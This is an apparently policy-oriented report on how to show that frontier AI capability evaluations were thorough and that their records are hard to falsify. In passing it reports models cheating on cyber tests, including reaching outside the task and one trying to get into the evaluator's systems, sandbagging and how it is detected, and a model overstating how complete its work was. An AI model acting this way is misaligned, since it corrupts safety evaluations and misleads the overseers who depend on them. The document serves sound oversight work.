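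Preparation can partly make up for a short access period. AISI designs and reviews its tests, and drafts the report, before it receives a model, so three days of access may follow months of work. But AISI can't finalize the prompts, tools and settings until it has the model, so a short period cuts into elicitation more than into any other part of the test.

Ten days may also be enough for a narrow job. METR ran only three tests on Mythos 5.1 and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It concluded that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. Reviewers would learn little from the ten days about how hard METR had tried to elicit the model's abilities, because most of the evidence came from Anthropic.

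An evaluator's statement that it ran out of time is better evidence of insufficient testing than the number of days it spent. After testing o1-preview and o1-mini, METR could not confidently set an upper limit on their abilities, because a little work on the scaffold had raised performance substantially and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop. Neither evaluator gave the model's developer a negative result to cite.

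### What hours reveal in financial auditing

Little data exists on whether longer capability tests find more, but researchers have measured the effect of time in financial auditing. *Audit effort and earnings management* (Caramanis and Lennox, 2008) compared the hours auditors worked on 9,738 audits in Greece between 1994 and 2002 with signs that the companies had exaggerated their profits.

One of these signs was unusually large "accruals", the part of reported profit that has not yet arrived as cash and depends on managers' estimates. When auditors worked fewer hours, unusual accruals were more often positive than negative, and the positive ones were larger. Companies were also more likely to push earnings up just enough to avoid reporting a loss.

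The study was not an experiment, and unusual accruals don't prove manipulation. But auditors might be expected to spend extra time on suspicious clients, which would make long audits look worse. The study found the opposite, which is reasonable evidence that managers are less able to manipulate the accounts when auditors spend more time on them.

Hours are useful evidence only if people report them honestly, and auditors often don't. *Auditor time budget pressure* (Otley and Pierce, 1996), a survey of senior audit staff at large firms in Ireland, found that staff working to tight budgets left hours off their timesheets and did the work less thoroughly. Auditors have a reason to underreport hours because their firms judge them on staying within budget, while an evaluator whose report will be judged on effort has a reason to overreport them.

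### What happened when doctors had to take longer

A colonoscopy resembles a dangerous capability test because the doctor searches for something that may not be there, and if the doctor finds nothing, the patient can't tell whether the search was careful. The doctor looks for growths mainly while withdrawing a camera from the bowel.

*Colonoscopic Withdrawal Times and Adenoma Detection during Screening Colonoscopy* (Barclay, Vicari and colleagues, 2006) studied 12 experienced doctors who performed 2,053 first-time screenings. The doctors' average times to withdraw the scope ranged from 3.1 to 16.8 minutes. Those who averaged at least six minutes found growths that were cancerous or could become so in 28.3% of patients, compared with 11.8% for the faster doctors. For more advanced growths, the rates were 6.4% and 2.6%.

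Removing a growth takes time, so doctors who found more would have had longer procedures anyway. The researchers avoided this problem by measuring withdrawal time only in procedures where the doctor removed nothing. Evaluators could similarly report the hours they spent on tasks the model never solved.

*Effect of Institution-Wide Policy of Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time* (Sawhney and colleagues, 2008) examined whether requiring a minimum time improved detection, as these results suggested it might. The study covered 42 doctors and 23,910 colonoscopies at a hospital that required at least seven minutes. Compliance rose from 65% to nearly 100%, but the doctors did not find more polyps (growths on the bowel wall).

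The most likely explanation is that the slower doctors in the first study took longer because they were more careful. A hurried doctor could comply with the rule by withdrawing the camera more slowly without looking any more carefully. The rule's possible effect was also limited because doctors already met the minimum time in about two-thirds of cases.

A minimum time can help when combined with better technique. In a second study, also published in 2008, Barclay and colleagues had doctors use a set inspection method for at least eight minutes, measured with a timer. The share of patients found to have growths rose from 23.5% to 34.7%. The study can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the extra time.

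Time on task can therefore be informative as long as nobody is trying to reach a particular number. If regulators treat 20 business days as a target, more tests will probably last 20 days without necessarily being better. A rule that also required evaluators to explain each major type of failure would be harder to satisfy by waiting.

### Judging skill

Suppose an expert has a 50% chance each day of finding a hidden capability and a novice has a 2% chance. The expert has a 75% chance of finding it within two days, while the novice needs 69 days to reach the same chance. If finding the capability requires a technique the novice has never heard of, no amount of time will be enough.

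According to the website Mindscale, outside testers working for rewards spent more than a thousand hours without finding a universal way past Anthropic's safeguards. AISI made some progress towards one in a brief period but didn't complete it. This is weak evidence that skill can matter more than time, because "some progress" is vague and many of the outside testers were probably skilled too.

Some of an expert team's effort dates from earlier projects. In the evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR's standard scaffold did much better than OpenAI's Codex. The model's estimated time horizon with Codex was under an hour. METR could not run both scaffolds on exactly the same tasks, and it suspects that Codex suits a different kind of work. But METR had been refining its own scaffold over previous evaluations, and the two-week total doesn't include that time.

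Qualifications are the easiest evidence of skill to check. The Code's indicators, a relevant PhD or three years' experience, help to exclude people who don't understand the danger, but they don't show that someone can elicit a model's abilities. A virologist may recognise a dangerous answer without knowing how to build a scaffold, and a good engineer may not notice that a recipe would fail in the laboratory. The record should show that the team had both kinds of skill and that the people with those skills worked together on the same tasks.

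A team's past results are better evidence. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports since March 2023, three of them done without the developer's involvement. A reviewer can pick a few of a team's old reports and compare them with what others achieved with the same models on the same or similar tasks soon after release. If outsiders repeatedly got far better scores using methods that were already public at the time of the team's tests, the team probably stops too early. The reviewer should also check whether the people who did the earlier work are still on the team.

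Old forecasts can be checked too, although the answer may be unclear. In November 2025, METR projected that OpenAI's models would have a 50% time horizon of at most about 13 hours by April 2026. In June 2026, it measured about 11 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol when it counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR doesn't consider either figure reliable. The forecast held up under METR's usual scoring, but the test tasks were no longer good enough to show whether it was correct.

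A record should also name the person who decided that the elicitation was sufficient. That person has a reputation to lose and can answer questions, such as why the team gave up on a particular attack. An organisation's name offers less assurance, because its best and worst testers can both publish under it.

### When AI agents do the elicitation

Person-hours become less informative as AI agents take over more of the work. Agents can build scaffolds, and they can read transcripts much faster than people.

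When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it used a monitor based on GPT-5 to search 385 runs for cheating. The monitor flagged 27, and METR's staff read those and confirmed 14. If reading one run takes 20 minutes, the staff spent nine hours reading, compared with 128 hours to read every run. The monitor had caught 95% of known cases in an earlier set, so reading most of the other runs would probably have made little difference. A similar monitor for sandbagging caught only 79% of artificial examples, so replacing human readers with it is riskier.

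A drop in person-hours may therefore mean that a team has become more efficient or more careless. OpenAI's reply to the Financial Times could be true, but to judge it, outsiders would need to know how well the automated tests worked. Counting the agents' hours doesn't help, because they are as easy to pad as token counts.

Better measures are how many different ideas the agents tried, how each one changed the score, how much compute they used and how often they find an ability that the evaluator knows is there. An outsider with access can also check automated work in a way that isn't possible with a human team's three weeks of work, by starting the same agent with the same instructions and seeing whether it makes similar progress.

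People still have to check the results. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 often presents guesses as facts and exaggerates how complete its work is. An agent with those habits might report that it had tried every reasonable scaffold when it had tried only four. METR also found the model below expert level in research judgement, which matters when someone has to decide what to try next. Human hours are most informative when they cover these decisions and checks, so the record should include:

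- the start and end of access for each version of the model, including interruptions
- hours of preparation before access began
- hours per person, divided into elicitation, repairs, analysis and writing
- hours spent on the tasks the model failed
- the work agents did, with their instructions, compute and results
- which results people checked, and what they changed

### Idle days, padded hours and borrowed names

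The simplest way to make a test look longer is to leave the model unused. A developer could grant 20 days of access and an evaluator could do all the work in the last three. A daily count of requests to the model would show this, and the developer can confirm the count from its own logs. On days with few or no requests, the team may have been reading transcripts or repairing tools, but then there should be notes or code changes from those days. A developer can also waste an evaluator's time by supplying a faulty version first, so the reviewer should count the days from when a working model arrived.

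Timesheets are easy to pad, since nobody outside the team sees the work. Padding is harder to hide when a reviewer compares the hours with time-stamped runs, code changes and messages. A tester who claims 60 hours of reading failed runs should have left comments on particular runs, and some of those comments should have led to repairs. Entries of exactly eight hours every day suggest that someone filled in the sheet afterwards. If the tester worked on several projects, the reviewer can ask for the total hours across all of them, which may be more than anyone could have worked. Honest records will have gaps too, because people think away from their computers, so a mismatch of a few hours is weak evidence of padding.

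An evaluator can also put a well-known expert's name on work that junior staff did. The logs record whose accounts started the runs and who wrote the code and notes, though a senior tester may reasonably leave all of that to others. An expert who spends three hours picking the two attacks worth trying can contribute more than a junior colleague does in a month, but the expert's choices should appear in dated messages or meeting notes. The reviewer can also call the expert, choose a failed run and ask what went wrong and what the team tried next. An expert who directed the work should be able to answer these questions with the transcript open.

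## What failed runs and known-answer checks reveal

Records of tokens, runs, scaffolds, training and hours show what an evaluator put into a test. The failed runs show whether that work gave the model a fair chance. A failure is evidence that the model lacks the ability if it misunderstood the problem despite having working tools and plenty of compute, but not if a tool crashed.

### Sorting the failures

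Someone has to read each failed run and assign it a cause. In the hypothetical test below, a model failed in 200 of 250 runs. The evaluator sorted these failures by cause, fixed the problems it could and reran the affected tasks.

| Cause | Typical signs in the transcript | Failed runs | Successes after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of ability | Working tools and enough budget, but wrong reasoning | 90 | Not rerun |
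| Refusal | The model declines, or a filter blocks it | 40 | 14 |
| Broken tool | Repeated errors, missing programs, cut-off output | 30 | 9 |
| Exhausted budget | The model is still making progress near the limit | 20 | 3 |
| Giving up early | The model calls the task impossible with most of its tokens left | 14 | 2 |
| Grading error | The scoring program rejects a right answer | 4 | 4 |
| Possible sandbagging | The model fails at steps it manages elsewhere | 2 | 0 |

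The repairs raised the score from 20% to 33%. Of the 110 doubtful failures, 78 failed again. Those that failed with everything working are better evidence that the model lacks the ability. A record should give all of these numbers and describe each repair.

Many runs fail for more than one reason, for example when a tool breaks and the model then gives up. METR offers two tests for whether a failure in the model's behaviour is spurious: whether an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct it, and whether the same mistake recurs in the same direction. A model that always underestimates how hard a task is may need only a line in the prompt to correct it, whereas one that errs in both directions probably has poor judgement. A model can likewise run out of tokens because the limit was too low or because it planned badly.

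Sandbagging is the hardest cause to identify, because a deliberate failure can look exactly like an unintentional one. One warning sign is that a model solves hard tasks but fails easier ones of the same kind. This pattern justifies more tests, such as fine-tuning the model on a demonstration, but it doesn't prove intent.

METR's *Resources* warns that evaluators will underestimate a model if they mistake fixable failures for real limits, and overestimate it if they treat real limits as spurious. An evaluator who wants a negative result has a reason to classify doubtful runs as "lack of ability". METR therefore asks for a written summary of what went wrong in every failed run, which a third party can compare with the transcript. It also helps if two people classify the same 50 runs separately and report how often they disagreed.

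### Why a high share of spurious failures shows weak effort

If many spurious failures remain in the final test, the evaluator probably made little effort, however much it spent. Finding these failures mostly requires reading the runs, and many are easy to fix. An evaluator that left them in either didn't read its runs or didn't act on what it read. Spending more on extra runs doesn't help, because repeating a task that lacks a required program only produces more failures.

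The share of spurious failures matters much less early on. A very good team may find that 40% of its first failures are spurious, and that isn't a problem if it fixes them before the final test. Refusals that remain because the developer withheld a helpful-only version of the model aren't a sign of low effort either.

A low share is weaker evidence in the other direction, because the evaluator usually does the sorting.

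### What AISI found in 6,390 transcripts

In October 2025, AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* showed how much evaluators can miss by looking only at a score. AISI had run nine models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, ten times each, with up to 2.5 million tokens per run. The models came from two developers, which AISI called A and B. The newest model from each solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

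Staff read a selection of failed runs from ten tasks, then used programs to measure what they had noticed. About 30% of model B4's runs were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in these runs were refusals. The model typically submitted these refusals as answers, and it called the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Judged by the number of messages or tool calls, these runs would have seemed some of the most thorough in the study.

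Other models had different problems. A warning about the developer's usage policy appeared in 31% of B5's transcripts. B1, B2 and B3 tended to stop working on tasks they found hard. In a sample of unsolved tasks, they declared the task unsolvable, asked for more information or gave the user instructions in 20% to 60% of their messages. Two of developer A's models hardly used their reasoning mode, although AISI had set it to "high".

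The study is good evidence that serious faults can go unnoticed in a professional test. It doesn't show how many more tasks the models would have solved without these faults, because AISI didn't fix them and test again. AISI thought B4 might have scored much higher.

### Software that reads transcripts

Nobody can read thousands of transcripts, each dozens of pages long. AISI and the company Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout, an open-source program that searches them with "scanners". A scanner may look for a fixed phrase or ask a language model a question about the transcript. According to AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, the ready-made scanners look for refusals, signs that the model knows it is in a test, and attempts to use tools that aren't there.

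In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) investigated unexpectedly low scores in hacking tests. They read a few transcripts and found that some agents had declined key steps as too dangerous. Searching for words such as "sorry" missed many refusals, so they had a language model sort the runs into four levels of refusal. The model's labels matched a researcher's in 99.0% of cases.

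The scanner also needed elicitation. In early trials it sometimes continued the hacking task instead of grading it, and its first definition of refusal left out cases where a model abandoned a task by calling it unsolvable. Refusals are also fairly easy to recognise, so the 99% figure is weak evidence of how well a scanner would find subtler faults. An evaluator that relies on scanners should report the error rate for each type of failure, measured against runs that a person has labelled. Those runs should include some that the scanner didn't flag, so that the failures it misses are counted too.

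Cost is rarely a good reason not to examine failed transcripts. AISI paid about £30 to ask a language model one question about 90 of them. At that rate, asking about all 6,390 would have cost about £2,100.

The newest tests are harder to follow because agents hand work to other agents. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that puts a run's events, token use and helper agents on one timeline, with links back to the transcript. The paper applies it to a research project by Claude Opus 4.7 that generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them by helper agents. A reviewer could use such a timeline to check whether a model lost track of its task just after the scaffold shortened its conversation history.

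Automated reading also gives the evaluator new choices, such as which model to use as the judge and how to define each category. A team could try several combinations and report the one with the fewest spurious failures. Pilditch and colleagues point out that judges can agree and still be wrong. They want evaluators to keep the transcripts, the selection of runs, the categories, the judges' settings and the stored results. Outsiders can then check the original labels, even if rerunning the same judges would now produce different ones.

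### How many transcripts to read

A reviewer can learn a lot by checking a small random sample of failed runs by hand, but a sample of only a few runs may miss the spurious failures. If a share *s* of the failed runs is spurious, a random sample of *n* contains none of them with probability (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

| Share of failures that are spurious | 5 read | 10 read | 30 read | 100 read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
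| 1% | 95% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

If 10% of failures are spurious, a reviewer who reads five failed transcripts has a 59% chance of finding no spurious failures, and one who reads 30 has a 4% chance. The EU Code's minimum of five samples is therefore only enough to reliably catch very common faults. If a reviewer reads 30 transcripts and finds no spurious failures, the true share could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. If three of the 30 are spurious, the true share could be as high as about 24%.

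These figures hold only if the reader recognises a spurious failure when they see it. They are also calculated for a single pool of runs, although many faults affect only one task. Suppose a model fails 40 tasks ten times each, and a corrupted file makes one of the tasks impossible. A reader who picked 30 transcripts at random would miss that task nearly half the time, but one who read a failed run from each task would be sure to see it.

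Dubois and colleagues suggest also selecting runs likely to reveal faults, such as those that ended near a limit or hit tool errors, and tasks where repeated attempts gave very different scores. This sample is better for finding faults but can't show how common they are, so the reviewer should keep it separate from the random one.

The reader should choose which transcripts to inspect, because an evaluator who knows which runs are faulty can leave them out. Random sampling doesn't prevent this if the evaluator can redraw in private until the sample contains no faulty runs. If 10% of runs are spurious failures, getting a clean sample of five takes fewer than two draws on average. A clean sample of 30 takes about 24, which a computer can do in a moment. The evaluator should therefore first give the reader a numbered list of all its runs, and the reader should then pick the numbers.

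### Cheating

Successful runs need checking too, because a model may find the answer without doing the task. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model checked for cheating had attempted it in AISI's cyber tests. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the task or probed the testing software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

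These were attempts to cheat, and AISI knows of no result it reported that a model achieved by cheating. It reads transcripts by hand before it publishes scores. Its automated monitor may have missed some attempts. Asking the models can't replace reading the transcripts, because the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

One attempt to cheat happened in a test that had no honest solution because AISI had misconfigured it. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. If many runs of one task end in cheating, the evaluator should check whether the task can be solved.

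The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reviewed its old test logs in 2025 and found that most attempts at cheating had failed. On the 40 Cybench hacking challenges, it found three cases in which GPT-5 got the answer from solutions posted online, and one in which o3 did. In another test, GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server by exploiting a particular flaw. It flooded the server with random data instead, and the scoring program counted this as a success. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), several language models scored each transcript for cheating, using a list of known tricks and information about the intended solution.

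Counting cheating as success inflates a score, but counting it as failure can make the score too low. METR found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same scaffold. When METR left out those runs, the model's estimated time horizon was 71 hours, between the earlier estimates that counted cheating as failure and as success. The range was wide, from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the longest tasks then had no data.

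A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. The best remedy is to close the loophole and rerun the task. If there is no time for that, the record should give the score under all three rules.

An evaluator who wants a negative result could also dismiss real successes as cheating. To prevent this, METR recommends changing and rerunning a suspicious task only if there is a clear bug, or if people who retry it find it much easier than before. A reviewer should therefore sample the discarded successes as well as the failures, especially if the discarded runs would have put the model over a danger threshold.

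### Testing the set-up on an older model

In a known-answer check, the evaluator applies its method to a model whose ability someone else has already established. Unlike reading transcripts, this doesn't depend on someone noticing what went wrong.

The simplest known-answer check uses an older model. If the best published score for last year's model on a set of public hacking tasks is 60%, the evaluator's set-up should get about 60% from it under the same scoring rules and token budget. With 200 runs, chance alone can move the score by up to about 7 points either way. A score of 57% is fine, but 40% means something is wrong with the tools, the scaffold or the budget. METR's guidelines include such a check, with GPT-4 as the example.

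The evaluator could make a known-answer check too easy by choosing a low published score as the target, so the reviewer should look up the best published score independently. If the dangerous capability test uses private tasks, the evaluator can run the check on public tasks of the same kind, though this won't reveal faults in the private tasks.

Passing a known-answer check shows that the tools work, that the scoring program accepts right answers and that the team can match others' results with an older model. It doesn't show that the team has elicited the new model's full capability. The new model may refuse tasks that the old one attempted, need ten times the tokens, work badly in the old one's scaffold or be better at recognising tests. A failure is more informative, because a set-up that can't reproduce an old result gives little reason to trust a new negative result.

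### Planted abilities

In a harder check, the evaluator receives several models, one or more of which have a hidden ability, and isn't told which. AISI's exercise with five models, described earlier, worked this way. METR suggests, but doesn't require, running the whole test on a password-locked model and checking that the lock doesn't change the score.

In the earlier calculation, diligent evaluators find a real capability 90% of the time and perfunctory ones 30% of the time. If a planted ability is just as hard to find, a pass on the known-answer check lowers the chance that the model has the real capability despite a negative result, as follows.

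| What the outsider knows about the evaluator | Chance that the capability exists |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.6% |
| It found one planted ability | 9.7% |
| It found three out of three | 4.9% |
| It found one easy planted ability | 13.7% |

Three passes bring the estimate close to 4.1%, the figure for an evaluator known to be diligent. The last row assumes that 98% of diligent evaluators and 80% of perfunctory ones would find the easy ability, so a pass does little to distinguish them. Password-locked models may also be too easy a test, since a single demonstration often unlocks them.

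Some of the models in the check should have nothing hidden, or an evaluator could pass by reporting a hidden ability every time. Someone other than the developer should plant the ability, because a developer that wants its evaluator to pass could choose one that is easy to find or give the evaluator a hint. Ideally, the evaluator shouldn't know which job is the check, since a team that knows may work harder than usual.

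Even a difficult check covers only the kind of ability that someone thought to plant. An evaluator who finds hidden hacking skills may still miss hidden knowledge of biology, or skills that a model hides in a way nobody has tried.

### Comparison with later results

Other testers sometimes get a higher score from the same model later. If both tests used the same model version, tasks and scoring, the difference between the scores directly measures how much the first test missed.

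Evaluators often use InterCode, a set of hacking tasks, to assess cyber risk. Researchers using Docent, a transcript-reading tool from the research group Transluce, found that some of the tasks lacked software the agent needed. *Analyzing long agent transcripts* reports that adding the software raised the success rate significantly. Because the fault was in the tasks, a careful reader of failed runs could have found it during the original tests.

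Liu and colleagues compared leaderboard entries for ordinary software work. Between the first and last entries with the same model and scaffold name, the success rate rose from 40% to 63%. Some of that 23-point gain may reflect methods that didn't exist when the first entry was made.

A later tester can separate under-elicitation from progress in elicitation methods by running the model in three set-ups. Suppose it scores 30% in the original set-up, 42% in the best scaffold that was public on the date of the first test, and 60% in today's best scaffold. The 12-point gap between the first two scores measures under-elicitation, and the 18-point gap between the last two measures progress since the first test, which more effort with the methods of the time would not have captured. All three runs need the same check for cheating, since leaked answers may also raise a later score.

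It is much easier to suspect that a test understated a model's ability than to measure by how much. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (2024), the blogger thezvi argued that OpenAI's o1 had done so badly on many of the company's danger tests that he wouldn't take them seriously as a measure of its ability. He may have been right, but a later tester would need the same tasks and the same version of the model to show it.

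A score with no known gap is only weak evidence of good work, because often nobody has tried to beat it. If others have tried, an evaluator's past gaps can help readers interpret its next report. A team whose last five results were about 12 points too low by the standards of the time has probably missed something similar again, and a reader can allow for that when a new score falls just below a threshold. METR recommends that evaluators estimate in advance how much further elicitation could add, then compare the estimate with what the model later does. The comparison requires the old model, so a developer that retires a model should keep a copy that evaluators can test.

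## Making the record hard to falsify

An effort record consists mostly of files that the evaluator wrote, and someone who wants a negative result can edit them. A reviewer checking the record months later needs evidence which the evaluator could not have changed or invented after seeing the result. Some ways of producing this evidence require almost no extra equipment or computing, while others require special chips or a lot of extra computing.

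### Writing the plan down first

Before the final test, the evaluator can write down the model version, the tasks, the number of runs, the token limit and the scoring rule, along with the conditions for stopping early or discarding a run. If the plan called for 20 runs per task and the report describes five, the reader can ask about the difference.

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) sets out a six-phase protocol. At the end of the third phase, before collecting any data, the evaluator submits the plan, privately or publicly, to a repository that timestamps it. The evaluator then explains every departure from the plan in the final report. Departures are acceptable because the purpose is to let readers see which decisions came before the results.

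Elicitation is hard to preregister because nobody can predict which bugs they will find. Carro and colleagues warn that their protocol doesn't suit purely exploratory work or very short timelines. An evaluator could address this by registering two plans. The first would fix the practice tasks, the test tasks and the rule for ending development. The second, filed once the scaffold is finished, would cover only the final test. Even a team with three days of access can write a page for each plan.

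An evaluator can also cheat by running the test first and registering the plan afterwards. Carro and colleagues suggest letting outsiders comment on the plan and ask for changes, which an evaluator who has already finished the test can't easily make. An outside evaluator can also register its first plan before it receives the model, and the developer can then confirm when access began. An evaluator could also register several private plans and reveal only the one that fits the results, so the repository should show how many plans each evaluator has registered.

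### Hashes

The developer may learn too much about the test from a public plan, so the evaluator can instead publish a hash of the plan. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. When the evaluator later shows the plan to a reviewer, the reviewer recalculates the hash and compares it with the published one.

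If the plan is a standard form with only a few blanks, the developer could hash every likely version until one matched. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing it prevents this.

Hashes can protect logs too. The evaluator calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the hash before it, so the last hash depends on the whole log. In a toy version with two-digit hashes, the evaluator starts with a hash of zero. For each run, they multiply the previous hash by 7, add the tokens used in millions, add 1 if the run succeeded, and keep the last two digits.

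| Run | Tokens (millions) | Result | Hash in the full log | Hash if someone drops run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | Failure | 48 | 48 |
| 2 | 50 | Failure | 86 | 86 |
| 3 | 31 | Success | 34 | – |
| 4 | 50 | Failure | 88 | 52 |
| 5 | 44 | Failure | 60 | 08 |

Suppose the evaluator has published the last hash, 60. If it then hands over a log without the successful run, the reviewer will calculate 08 instead. If it relabels run 3 as a failure, the reviewer will get 11. This example has only 100 possible hashes, so the evaluator could adjust the token counts until the log gave 60 again. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, which is too many for this to work.

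An evaluator that publishes its hashes only after all five runs can drop run 3 and calculate a consistent hash chain from the other four. It should therefore log the start of each run before anyone knows the outcome, and send the latest hash to an outside time-stamping service at least every hour. If it then drops a run, the log will still show a start with no matching end. The log should be append-only, so that people can add entries but not change or delete them, and someone other than the evaluator should hold a copy.

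A variation called a Merkle tree helps reviewers who want only a few transcripts. The evaluator hashes every transcript, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left. It publishes that hash. For a test with 1,000 runs, the evaluator can later prove that a given transcript was in the set by supplying the transcript and ten hashes. The reviewer can pick run numbers at random after publication, when it is too late to swap the transcripts.

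A hash shows that nobody has changed a log since a certain time, but not that the log is accurate or complete. An evaluator can hash an invented run as easily as a real one, or do extra runs on an account that the log leaves out.

### Independent counters

An evaluator can leave a run out of its log, but the company whose servers ran the model will normally have counted the tokens to charge for them. These counts can include details such as reasoning tokens and re-used input, which *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists among the figures that companies already return to their customers.

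Suppose an evaluator reports 400 runs and 2 billion tokens, while the developer's billing records show 2.3 billion. At an average of 5 million tokens per run, the missing 300 million would be enough for 60 more runs. The gap may have an innocent cause, such as practice runs, requests that failed halfway and were restarted, or a grading model that used the same account. Using separate accounts for practice, final runs and grading removes most of this doubt. If the log shows more tokens than the billing records, the evaluator may have invented runs, or the two sides may have counted re-read text differently. Even if the totals match, some of the reported effort may be padding.

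Before the first run, the evaluator should check that somebody is keeping the detailed records. According to noze's company blog post *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Amazon's Bedrock service for running models doesn't log individual requests unless the customer turns logging on.

The comparison fails when the developer tests its own model, because the same company then produces both numbers. If the developer rents its computers, the cloud provider's bill is independent, but it shows only how long the machines ran, not what they did. A capability test may also be a tiny fraction of everything the developer runs, so putting the test on its own rented account would make the bill more informative. A developer that owns its cloud, as Google does, would need an outside auditor to read the counters directly.

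An outside evaluator may worry that checking the totals will let the developer see its tests. The developer needs to share only the number of tokens each account used per day, and no text. Daily totals are safer than figures for each run, which could reveal how long the tasks are. Both sides should publish a hash of their totals before either reveals them, so that neither can adjust its numbers to match the other's.

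The developer could still read the prompts as they pass through its servers. Many evaluators rely on contracts and promises not to keep logs, but *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that these only work if the evaluator trusts the developer. Secure hardware can reduce the need for that trust.

### Secure hardware

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer. The chip encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter what runs there. The chip can also produce an attestation, which is a signed statement of exactly which software it has loaded. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use these features to test a model in four steps:

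1. The enclave starts, and the chip signs a hash of the software in it.
2. The developer and the auditor check the signature. The developer then sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test code and questions.
3. The enclave runs the test and produces one overall result.
4. The chip signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, code and questions to that result, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.

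This proves that a particular program tested a particular model and got a particular score, without either side seeing the other's files. The program could also count runs and tokens and include the counts in the signed result.

The 2025 prototype was slow because it ran on ordinary processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on a graphics chip (GPU), the usual hardware for these models. At that price, a run of 50 million tokens would cost $2,900. The largest model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to fit. It scored 51% on a general knowledge test, compared with 59% for the uncompressed version on the GPU. An evaluator that accepts a compressed model to get an attestation may therefore only prove that a weaker model failed.

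Newer chips have removed most of the slowdown from this protection. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared the same machine with its protection on and off, using models of up to 397 billion parameters. With good settings, the protection slowed models by only about 1–3%, although the slowdown could be 30–40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for a vendor, Confidential.ai, and they measured speed, not whether the protection can withstand an attack. Their tests used up to eight GPUs in one machine, whereas *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still described secure hardware in April as limited to one GPU, which is now out of date.

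In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported the first test of this kind that protected both a company's closed model and another organisation's private questions. The model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the questions came from a private reserve of the benchmarking organisation MLCommons. They covered subjects including weapons and cyberattacks, and no model had ever processed them. The research institute AVERI encrypted the questions so that Google could not read them, and it judged the answers. The team found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

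AVERI still had to trust Google in several ways. Some of the code that ran the model was proprietary, so AVERI could not inspect all of it. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system from its source code and get an identical copy. Google's services also signed and checked the attestation. Anyone who suspects Google of rigging a test of its own model would want another company to sign and check it instead.

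Everyone also has to trust the chip maker. noze quotes an NVIDIA document that excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what its H100 chip protects against, which matters if the developer has the machine in its own building. A developer could also cheat more simply, by discarding a bad result and repeating the test. This would be possible in the system that Trask and colleagues built if the two sides chose to send the result only to the developer. A public entry at the start of every test, as well as at the end, would make the repeats visible.

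Both demonstrations gave a model a list of prompts. A hacking test also needs tools and a practice network, and the attestation does not cover any part of these that runs outside the enclave.

### Mathematical proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a computation gave a certain output without revealing secret inputs such as the model's weights. Anyone can check the proof without trusting a chip maker.

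South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, used zkSNARKs, a type of cryptographic proof, to verify test results. The developer publishes a hash of the weights, then proves for each question that a model with that hash gave the reported answer. The largest language models they used were small GPT-2-type models, and every generated token needed its own proof. To save time, they suggested giving the answers immediately and the proofs later, or proving only answers that an outsider picks at random.

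The models have since become much larger. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a new system and describes two others, zkLLM and Anthropic's FlashProve. The cost given for FlashProve comes from Song.

| System | Largest model | Reported cost | Important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes for one inference | Approximates some of the model's operations |
| Sable, November 2026 | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, or 41–50 times the normal computation | About 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights |
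| FlashProve, November 2026 | 401 billion | 71–93 times as long as a model normally takes to read the text | By default, each proof checks one token |

Sable therefore suits open-weight models, or auditors who are already allowed to see the weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but it works on passages of 1,024 tokens. The longest text in Sable's tests was 16,384 tokens, while an agent's conversation can easily reach 200,000.

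Both systems also replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole numbers, because ordinary rounding varies from one machine to another. In Sable, the whole-number version's most likely next word matches the original model's only 86% of the time. A proof about the whole-number version therefore does not fully apply to the model customers use, so the evaluator should compare the two versions on a few of the actual tasks.

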